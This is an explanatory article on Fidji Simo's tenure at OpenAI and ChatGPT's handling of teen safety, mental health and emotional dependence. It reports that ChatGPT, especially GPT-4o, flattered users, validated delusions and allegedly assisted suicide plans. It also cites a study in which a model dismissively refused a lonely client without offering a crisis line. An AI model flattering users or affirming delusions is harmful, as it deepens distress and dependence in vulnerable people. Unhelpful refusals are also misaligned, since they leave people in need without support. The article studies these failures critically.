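# Fidji Simo on teen safety, mental health and user wellbeing in ChatGPT

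## Fidji Simo's job at OpenAI and the harms alleged against ChatGPT

Fidji Simo is a technology executive who ran the applications business of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, from August 2025 until she went on medical leave in April 2026. More than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Simo started the job just as families began to sue OpenAI over suicides and delusions that they blamed on the chatbot, and she named mental health as one of her first two initiatives. Her statements on emotional support, distress, attachment and the protection of teenagers therefore come from an executive who could change the product, at a company being sued over how it had built it.

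Simo spent a decade at Facebook and rose to head the Facebook app (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*). She then became chief executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company, and helped take it public. She had been on OpenAI's board for about a year when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on May 7, 2025, that she would join as "CEO of Applications" and report to him. She started that August. At the end of her first week, Heath (2025) wrote in *The power shift inside OpenAI* that he expected her to oversee most of the company's roughly 3,000 employees. Her largely commercial task, as he described it, was to turn a chaotic, unprofitable startup into a disciplined public company.

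Altman's message, which OpenAI (2025) published, also divided responsibilities between him and Simo. Applications took in the business and operational teams "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". Research, Compute and Safety Systems continued to report to Altman, who said he would stay closely involved in key decisions. In practice, this gave Simo authority over ChatGPT as a product, including its features and the controls around them, while Altman kept the training of the underlying models and the central safety team. This division matters for judging her because the complaints against ChatGPT concern both areas. A model's tendency to flatter people comes mostly from training, while memory features and settings for parents are closer to product decisions.

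When Simo's leave began in April 2026, OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, took over the product organization (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). In July she moved to a part-time advisory role because of a chronic illness (Stanciuc, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*, 2026). Brockman kept responsibility for ChatGPT, and there was no plan to hire a successor to Simo (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure*, 2026).

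### The first lawsuits

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against the company. Adam had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later confided in it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot drew him away from his family and that it "validated, encouraged and assisted" his plans, in the words of their lawyers' announcement, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).

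In their complaint, the Raines' lawyers alleged that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, that the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content (Fortune, 2025). If the last figure is right, it is the most awkward of the three for OpenAI, because it would mean the company's software repeatedly detected the subject and the conversations continued anyway.

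On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of them had died by suicide, including Amaurie Lacey, aged 17. The other three alleged psychological injury. One was Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, whose lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. He claims that he used ChatGPT as an ordinary reference tool for more than two years before its behaviour changed and it drew him into delusions that lost him money and damaged his reputation (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*).

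The plaintiffs all argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for most of this period, to hold people's attention, and that dependence was the foreseeable result. Their lawyers made this argument in a petition to have the cases handled together, which a judge granted in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). They point to a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms that suggested empathy, replies that affirmed whatever the user felt, a push to keep each conversation going, and availability at any hour, which could take the place of other people. They add that OpenAI tested the model too little and failed to warn its users. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* reports the related allegation that the company cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o sooner.

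The claims are mostly for product liability, which lets people sue over a dangerous design or a missing warning. Some plaintiffs also plead negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness in itself. A plaintiff can win on defective design or negligence without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended to harm a user. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, posted the petition in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) with a warning that it presents only one side's case.

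### Sycophancy and how it can feed a delusion

The theory centres on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of telling them what is true or useful. Developers can cause it unintentionally. They train a chatbot partly on people's reactions to its answers, so that it gives more of the kind people like. Because people like praise and agreement, the model will drift towards both unless developers measure the drift and correct for it.

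*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is the best account of how this happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company was choosing between candidate updates to GPT-4o. In trials with live users, people preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version prolonged conversations and validated users too much. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25, then withdrew it two days later after users complained about absurd flattery. Staff traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI had no finished test for sycophancy at the time, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

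The withdrawal did less than it seemed to, because OpenAI went back to its late March version, which was also among "the last couple of" updates that Altman publicly called too sycophantic. OpenAI made the March version the default again because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Most people find a flattering chatbot merely annoying, but repeated flattery can be dangerous. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he may have discovered a very important formula. A friend would probably show doubt at some point, but a sycophantic model praises the idea and elaborates on it. Its reply becomes part of the text from which it generates the next one, so the conversation proceeds as if the discovery were real. The man takes the fluent, knowledgeable reply as independent evidence, when it is mainly his own suggestion, better worded. He grows more certain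 and asks for more. After hundreds of messages he may be very confident, although he has learned nothing new that bears on the formula.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In one case, a corporate recruiter in Toronto came to believe he had invented a formula that would break the internet, because ChatGPT told him so. Clinicians told the reporters that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, are especially vulnerable. These cases show that such crises happen, but not how often ChatGPT started one or became involved in one already under way, and there is no comparison group of similar people who never used it.

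OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied dependence by surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month of daily use. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The results don't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used ChatGPT more.

The reporting supports a somewhat weaker charge than the plaintiffs make. It shows that managers let measures of return visits outweigh a warning from their own staff, but not that anyone set out to make users dependent. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company tracks return visits because they show that the product is useful. A court could still find the weaker charge enough for negligence.

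### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint on November 25, 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company's lawyers also argued that he had misused the product. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to treat the output as their only source of truth.

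OpenAI said in a public statement the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Adam's earlier history bears directly on causation, and the Raines will have to answer it, but it helps OpenAI less against plaintiffs such as Brooks, who allege no earlier illness. The hundred referrals are compatible with the family's account, since a chatbot can offer a crisis line in one message and something harmful in another. OpenAI acknowledged after the suit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The appeal to the terms of use seems to be OpenAI's weakest argument. Companies build safeguards for people such as teenagers in suicidal crisis, and it is hard to see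 why Adam's breach of the terms should count against him when the question is whether those safeguards worked.

### The cases in 2026

The litigation grew quickly in 2026, while the courts dealt mostly with procedure. On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve California cases, including the Raines', into one proceeding, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI had supported the move, which the Raines opposed. By August 4, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

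In a separate federal case, a judge refused on April 13 to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose family blames ChatGPT for a murder-suicide. The judge rejected the argument that the suit should be dismissed because the family had already sued in state court on behalf of his mother's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT was defective or caused a death.

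One earlier decision, in a similar case against Character.AI, gives the plaintiffs some encouragement. The judge let most of a family's claims against the company, whose chatbots play characters, go forward and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. That ruling, too, was about whether the case could continue.

More complaints followed in the summer. A mother sued over her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*), and a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had driven him further into his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family says he had no history of mental health problems and that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led him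 to see life as suffering.

The same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Their main charge is deception. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to build dependency. Bernard and Hendrix note that these claims closely follow the states' earlier ones against Meta, Facebook's parent company. A deception claim shifts the argument from what caused one person's death towards what OpenAI told the public about its product.

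### What happened before Simo arrived

Much of the conduct alleged in the early complaints took place before Simo became an executive at OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the failed update in April 2025, the month Adam Raine died. His parents sued four days after Heath described Simo as finishing her first week. The court's February 2026 order lists OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants, but not Simo.

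Simo was, however, on OpenAI's board during part of the period, though nothing in the reporting connects her with the decisions about GPT-4o. The commercial pressure also continued after she took over applications. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who reported the memo, do not say what part Simo had in it.

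Simo's public remarks from these months address the risk in general rather than any plaintiff's case. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) credited her with overseeing the introduction of parental controls. It quoted her telling Wired that "every week new behaviors emerge with features that we launch", and that each was another safety challenge. She called the path "uncharted". Her description fits a company that discovers problems as people use its products, but it fits the April update less well because OpenAI's own staff had identified that problem before the release.

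## Emotional support as empowerment and the duty to foresee harm

On July 21, 2025, a few weeks before she started at OpenAI, Simo published an essay on the company's website, *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (Simo, 2025). She hoped AI would empower people, by which she meant giving more of them the means to decide and act for themselves. She listed six such means: knowledge, health, creative expression, economic freedom, time and support. Under "Support", she wrote that for many people the biggest obstacles are self-doubt, isolation and burnout. Her business coach, Katia, had transformed her career, and she had long joked that everyone needs a "Katia in their pocket". She thought ChatGPT could now offer that kind of coaching to many people.

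As an argument, the passage runs roughly like this:

1. Many people don't feel comfortable confiding in family or friends, and most have no therapist or coach they can call regularly.
2. A chatbot is available all day and knows the user's circumstances.
3. It fills a gap and does not replace human connection.
4. Putting feelings into words without fear of judgement helps people understand themselves and move forward.
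5. Wide access to such a chatbot therefore empowers people.

Simo's examples were mostly ordinary troubles: a career setback, grief, a spiral of thoughts at the end of the day, and preparing for a tough conversation. Much of the disagreement with her arises because people in acute distress, who may be in immediate danger, also use ChatGPT.

### Is a chatbot better than nothing?

Few people dispute that many go without help, but it is harder to say whether a chatbot leaves them better off than having nobody to talk to. Simo came closest to answering this in a Wired interview, Schiffer's *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful* (2025), although she was responding to the complaint that AI produces "slop". She described a friend with a small business who got a business plan from ChatGPT. The plan was not what Goldman Sachs would have written, but the friend would never have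 access to Goldman Sachs, and it was far better than anything she had had before. Simo called this "raising the floor". She had made a similar point about mental health a month earlier, saying that many people can't afford a therapist.

The comparison with a business plan is imperfect because the friend can show a weak plan to an accountant before she spends any money, while a person in despair at 3 a.m. may have nobody to check a reply with. A bad reply can also leave that person worse off than no reply would. The floor argument therefore needs some evidence that harmful replies are rare or mild compared with the helpful ones.

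*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the evidence on the other side. From May 2023 to October 2024, the researchers, most of them at Brown University, observed seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, a method that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors instructed general-purpose models to use the method, played the client in 110 sessions with them, and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong. The researchers also took 27 public transcripts of sessions with human counsellors and had a model write replies in the counsellor's place. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the results. The team identified 15 kinds of ethical violation from the two sets of material.

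Some of the failures involved accepting a client's belief too readily, and others involved refusing to engage. In one simulated session, a client said she felt her father wished she had never been born. The model told her what a heavy burden that was to bear, where a therapist would have questioned the belief. In another, a client wrote that she felt lonely and depressed. The model replied that it was unable to help and that she should talk to a professional or someone she trusted, but it didn't give her a crisis line. One of the psychologists pointed out that the client had been describing rejection and the chatbot then rejected her too.

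The study tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama and Claude from the same period, so it did not cover GPT-4o, the model at issue in the lawsuits, or anything newer. It catalogues kinds of failure without estimating how often each occurs. It involved no patients and had no comparison group of people who received no help. It is therefore good evidence that a chatbot with therapeutic instructions does not meet a therapist's standards, but much weaker evidence that a lonely person would be better off without one. Zainab Iftikhar, who led the work, does not draw that second conclusion. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), she says that AI could reduce barriers to care and that human therapists commit these violations too. But she stresses that therapists are accountable to licensing boards and can face malpractice claims, while no established rules cover chatbots.

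Newer work suggests that having the model decline risky conversations doesn't solve the problem. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), a test of language models against Australian ethical rules, found that how often a model refused was a poor guide to how ethically it behaved. Many models also brought up American services, such as suicide hotlines, even though the testers had told them to answer for Australia. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to offer the same support worldwide.

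### Knowing the user, and leaving room for other people

Simo wrote that AI coaches could draw on "their full understanding of all aspects of your life". That overstates what a chatbot knows, which is mostly the user's own account of events. A friend may have met the user's father, or noticed that the user stopped sleeping last month, and can disagree on that basis. Better memory lets a model recall more of what the user has told it, but the account is still one-sided. In a May 2025 post about its failed GPT-4o update, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI acknowledged that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The plaintiffs' lawyers count memory and round-the-clock availability, the two advantages Simo named, among the features that made ChatGPT addictive. In July Simo treated knowledge of the user simply as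 a benefit, though she returned to personalisation in a later essay.

Simo's claim that the chatbot fills a gap is partly a statement of intent, and she weakened it in the same passage. She wrote that even people who have a therapist or coach often see them for an hour a week or less, whereas the AI is there throughout the day. That is a case for giving a chatbot to people who already have human support. Whether it adds to their other relationships or takes time from them depends on how they use it. TechRadar's *'Many people don't feel comfortable opening up to family or friends'* agreed that Simo had a point but raised the concern that people would begin to shy away from friends, family and human therapists.

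The month-long study by OpenAI and MIT did not establish whether heavy use makes people lonelier. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) leaves open for research which groups are most susceptible to the illusion that a chatbot understands them, but suggests adolescents, people in acute distress and people with little digital experience as candidates. By February 2026 Simo was talking about preventing "the bad kind of attachments", which concedes that filling a gap is not the only possible result.

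Simo hoped that AI would help people "truly understand themselves", but the counsellors and psychologists in the Brown study found that the models tended to lecture and to impose solutions without asking for context, which left clients less room to reach their own conclusions. One counsellor said the model made quite a few mistakes but described being "knowledgeable enough to redirect it in the right direction". A user without that training may not notice the mistakes. If so, people who already know something about therapy would gain most from the chatbot, and the people Simo most wanted to reach would face more of the risk. Iftikhar and colleagues anticipate this risk but did not compare expert users with novices.

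Simo's argument is fairly convincing for the everyday uses she listed, where a mediocre reply does little harm and the user can ignore it. It is much less convincing for someone who can no longer judge the reply, a case the July essay does not address separately.

### From the July essay to the Meta comparison

In the essay, Simo warned that a new technology can "further concentrate wealth and power in the hands of a few", and that companies therefore have to be deliberate about how they build and share it. She also accepted that AI would eliminate some jobs, but she did not mention psychological harm. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on May 2, had already named mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns raised by the company's flattering update. Simo was on the board at the time. Her first public case for emotional support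 therefore left out its main danger, although an essay introducing a new executive is not a risk assessment, and the omission doesn't show that she was unaware of the problem.

By October she was discussing AI's benefits and dangers together. In *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says AI investment frenzy 'new normal,' not bubble* (2025), AFP asked her about people who worry about AI's dangers. She said her job was to make sure the technology's good side was realized and to "mitigate the bad side". She gave mental health as an example, saying that users had told her they went to ChatGPT in tough moments when they had nobody else to talk to, and that parents had told her its advice had helped them with their children. "But at the same time," she said, "we need to make sure that the model behaves as expected." She then listed parental controls and the company's plan to predict users' ages.

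One could read the two texts together as saying that safety is part of empowerment. A chatbot that feeds a delusion leaves its user less able to decide and act, so it fails by Simo's own measure, however much the user enjoys it. This is an interpretation that Simo did not state in the July essay, to AFP or to Wired. Her talk of a good side and a bad side more naturally fits a looser view, in which a company pursues the benefits and limits the harms. That view leaves open how much harm is acceptable in exchange for wide access.

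In November, Wired asked Simo which risks she wanted to push OpenAI to take. She replied, "I don't think we did well at Meta" at anticipating the risks that its products would create in society. She said those risks were "very real" at OpenAI, and that it had "the culture and the prioritization to really address up-front" what lay ahead. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025) notes that Simo ran the main Facebook app for her last two and a half years at Meta, so her "we" includes herself.

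### Foreseeing harm and repairing it

The comparison with Meta sets a standard for judging OpenAI. Foreseeing harm means working out before a release whom the product could hurt and how, testing for it, and changing or delaying the product if the test goes badly. Repairing harm means finding it among people already using the product and correcting the cause. Every company that serves hundreds of millions of people has to do both, but repair starts only after someone has come to harm or close to it.

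Most of what Simo described to Wired was fixing problems after they occurred. She said OpenAI was trying to spot as many of the chatbot's bad responses as possible and then "constantly refine our models". Psychological harm was also no longer just a prediction when Wired published the interview on November 17, eleven days after seven lawsuits were filed and nearly three months after the Raines filed theirs.

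Working this way has a reasonable defence. With 800 million weekly users, some problems are too rare or subtle for any test before release to reveal. Simo gave the example of mania, where the words alone look harmless. What the company learns from one user's transcript can also protect later users. Simo could also point to some precautions taken in advance. When Schiffer suggested that Sora, OpenAI's video app, had launched with minimal guardrails, Simo disagreed, saying that parents could control from the start how the app used their child's likeness and during which hours the child used it.

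The failed GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released before Simo ran ChatGPT and despite its own testers' doubts, is harder to defend this way. It shows that addressing a risk up front would require a rule that lets such doubts stop a launch even when users like the product. Simo talked to Wired about culture and priorities but described no such rule.

### Growth, advertising and safeguards under one executive

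Applying a rule like that costs money, and Simo was also responsible for making money. Schiffer described her as running ChatGPT and "basically every function that might make OpenAI money". According to *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief* (Heath, 2025), she was looking in September 2025 for someone who would report to her, bring advertising to ChatGPT and oversee all of OpenAI's monetization. A Business Insider profile, quoted at length in Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI's 'CEO of Applications'* (2026), cited a Deutsche Bank projection of $143 billion in losses between 2024 and 2029. OpenAI called the figure incorrect.

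The objection is that an executive in this position will tend to favour whatever keeps people coming back, and will easily believe that it is also good for them. OpenAI faced a choice between the two during her tenure. In his "Code Orange" message of October 2025, Nick Turley told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to the New York Times investigation excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The message also linked to his memo on raising daily use.

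OpenAI's Safety Systems team reported to Altman, so Simo did not control all of the company's safety work, and someone outside her organisation had the standing to object. This check was limited, because Altman was also responsible for the company's finances, and Simo told Business Insider that he deferred to her when he didn't feel strongly about a question.

Advertising makes the conflict sharper. A free user's extra conversation costs OpenAI computing power, and without ads it brings in nothing directly. With ads it also brings in some money, so the company gains a new reason to want that user back tomorrow. Simo set out her answer in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a post she signed on January 16, shortly before the first tests. It has five principles:

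- Advertising supports OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they carry a clear label.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation or pay for a version without ads.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

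During the test, OpenAI would also not show ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near conversations about sensitive topics such as mental health. Simo showed foresight by announcing these exclusions before anyone had seen an ad.

In a podcast interview that February, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, she told Heath (2026) that the model does not know an ad is on the screen unless the user asks about it. It then gives a neutral assessment, even an unflattering one, which she expected some brands to hate. She also said that ads would remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue for "probably forever". MediaPost's *Simo: How OpenAI Ads, Adult Mode Will Work* quotes her as saying that the purpose of the money was to "continue serving billions of users" with the best models. This ties advertising to her July argument that wide access empowers people, since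 someone has to pay for those who can't.

This responds specifically and fairly well to the fear that advertisers will buy ChatGPT's recommendations, but it does less about the fear that ChatGPT will make people dependent. A company can keep its promise not to maximize the length of a visit and still push for more daily visits, as in the October memo. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the week the ad tests began, made a similar point in a New York Times essay that DT Next republished. She expected the first ads to follow the principles but feared that later ones would not, because the business would create strong incentives to override them. She did not object to advertising as such, and agreed that it could keep AI within reach of people who cannot pay. She wanted a board that included independent experts and users' representatives and had binding authority over how the company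 used conversations for advertising.

Simo's account has no equivalent of that board. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot audit whether OpenAI has tuned an answer to favour a product. They are equally unable to check whether it has tuned one to bring them back. The exclusions for minors and for mental health appear in the description of the test, not in the five principles, so OpenAI could drop them without breaking any of those principles. The exclusions also depend on software recognising a teenager or a sensitive conversation.

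On March 26, 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that the pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and announced that it would expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Trust is the wrong measure for this purpose, because a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may trust it completely. OpenAI later promised more markets and formats, and said it would explore letting businesses interact with consumers "in more native ways in ChatGPT".

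## Recognising distress and limiting emotional dependence

In *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful*, Simo gave Wired an example of why it is hard to tell whether a user is in acute distress. Someone tells ChatGPT that he feels super great, hasn't slept in two days and is on top of the world. His words seem fine, she said, but a clinical psychologist would recognise mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people need little sleep and may act recklessly.

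A suicidal user will often mention death or hopelessness, which software can look for. A manic user may just sound like someone with good news. High spirits combined with two nights awake are a clue, but an ambiguous one, since he might have a newborn or a deadline. A clinician would ask whether he feels tired, how long he has been like this and whether it is normal for him. A chatbot that only matches his mood will congratulate him, and a sycophantic one will encourage whatever he plans to do next.

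Simo said OpenAI was working with psychologists to pick up the signal and have "a strategy to intervene". She also said it is "really annoying" if ChatGPT tells an adult who is merely excited that he may be having a manic episode. After one mistaken warning, he may ignore the next or stop mentioning his sleep. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how ChatGPT responds, since a question about sleep does almost none, while a mistaken message to the user's family could do real damage.

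### Why a rare condition produces so many errors

Any detector misses some people it should flag and wrongly flags others, and when the condition is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the correct flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Out of 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, which leaves more than 799 million without such signs. The post gives no error rates for OpenAI's detector, so the rates below are assumptions used only to show the arithmetic.

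| Assumed detector | Cases it catches | Other users it wrongly flags | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 1% | 56,000 | 8 million | 6% |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 168,000 | 800,000 | 33% |

The sensitive detector finds 504,000 of the 560,000 people. It also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 8 million users, so about 16 of every 17 flags are wrong. The strict detector avoids flagging most of those 8 million, but it misses three times as many cases, and two-thirds of its flags are still wrong. For a detector to catch 90% of cases with half of its flags correct, it could wrongly flag only about one unaffected user in 1,600. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, OpenAI needs a better signal, which is presumably what it wanted from the psychologists.

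The 0.07% estimate is also uncertain because it depends on what OpenAI's system flags. If the system wrongly flagged 0.03% of users, that would add 240,000 people to the count, while missed cases would lower it. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI's post covers three overlapping groups of users. It compares an updated GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model on October 3, with older models.

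| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people, out of 800 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in poor responses in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor responses to hard cases, judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
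| Acceptable responses in an automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The figures on distressed users are OpenAI's own estimates, but in Fortune, Paoli credited the finding to an audit of OpenAI by the BMJ, a medical journal. An audit would mean that someone outside the company had checked the figures.

These figures count people in distress who used ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT made ill. Simo told Wired that because ChatGPT has so many users and mental illness is so common, some people would of course turn to it in acute distress. Her point is fair, since nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, according to figures in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

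More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the update, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious situations, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In the automated tests, another language model graded each response against OpenAI's policies, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

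### Had OpenAI "massively reduced" bad responses?

Three weeks after the post, Simo told Wired that in the last few months OpenAI had "massively reduced the prevalence of negative mental health responses". The live-use figures support this claim if one accepts OpenAI's definition of a bad response. The clinicians' ratings support a more modest claim, since on hard cases the new model still gave roughly half to three-fifths as many undesirable answers as GPT-4o.

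The automated scores probably deserve the least weight, although they look the most impressive. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so those models started with low scores and almost any later model would look like an improvement. The rise from 27% to 92% is good evidence that OpenAI fixed much of what it set out to fix, but weaker evidence about problems it had not thought to include.

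The reductions in live use are also relative. OpenAI did not disclose what share of responses was poor before the update, so readers cannot work out what share is still poor. It did not follow users to see how they fared, either.

Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, had already warned on his Substack that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, juxtaposed his warning with the October post, whose subtitle announces the 65% to 80% reduction. The warning applies most to the reductions, because outsiders cannot check them without OpenAI's data. A company thinking only of its image would be unlikely to announce that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, or that its own experts disagree roughly a quarter of the time. Platformer hoped for updated figures within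 six months or a year, but OpenAI's posts on its mental health work in February and May 2026 contain no new estimates of prevalence.

There is some support from outside OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab found the newer model significantly better in conversations that simulated mental health crises. The lab had worked with OpenAI before, so it was not fully independent.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports internal tests of how ChatGPT responds to danger that becomes clear only over time. In long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. When the warning signs appeared across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave no starting level.

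Part of this improvement comes from what OpenAI calls safety summaries. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them if a serious concern arises in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. The method would suit the sleepless user in Simo's example well, since mania may be easier to see over a week of chats than in one cheerful message. But so far OpenAI has applied it only to suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

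In the October post, OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests before each future model release. This comes closer to the foresight that Simo thought Meta had lacked, although the post doesn't specify a score that would stop a launch.

### Alerting a trusted contact

OpenAI announced a trusted contact feature in February 2026, while Simo still ran ChatGPT, and began to release it on May 7, the month after her leave began. It is optional and open to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

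1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and offers ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in. The message includes no chat details.

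Human review is a sensible answer to the arithmetic above. The software can flag cases broadly, and reviewers can remove many of the false alarms before a friend is notified, but they cannot recover the cases that the software missed.

The idea also came from outside Simo's side of the company. In October 2025 Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems, told Platformer about exploratory work on making it easier to message an emergency contact. Simo's case for emotional support began with people who have nobody they feel able to confide in, and they may have no one to nominate for the feature. Her example of mania would not trigger an alert either, because only self-harm does.

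### Telling emotional reliance from ordinary comfort

OpenAI looks for signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Many people take comfort from ChatGPT without reaching that point. For example, a widower might talk to it most evenings and still have lunch with his sister on Sundays. If he starts cancelling the lunches because the chatbot is easier company, the conversations are displacing time with her and he is coming to rely on them. ChatGPT can't detect this change unless he mentions the lunches.

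In an example OpenAI published of how it wants the model to respond, a user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks him, says it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them, and asks what makes their conversations feel easier or better. Platformer objected to the closing question, which invites a possibly dependent user to keep talking and to list what he likes about the chatbot. A therapist might ask much the same question to find out what was missing elsewhere in his life, so it isn't necessarily a bad one. That depends on whether the model uses the answer to steer him back towards people.

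### The husband who always agrees

Simo was more cautious about personalisation in November 2025 than she had been in July. That month OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a more conversational tone and a choice of eight personalities, including the default. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo welcomed the variety but wrote that extreme personalisation would not help people if it only reinforced their worldview. She wrote that if she could change her husband's character, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but that this would be a mistake. She argued that people need companions who adapt to them but also push back, and that AI should do the same. OpenAI therefore had to work out how to put "long-term value over short-term satisfaction".

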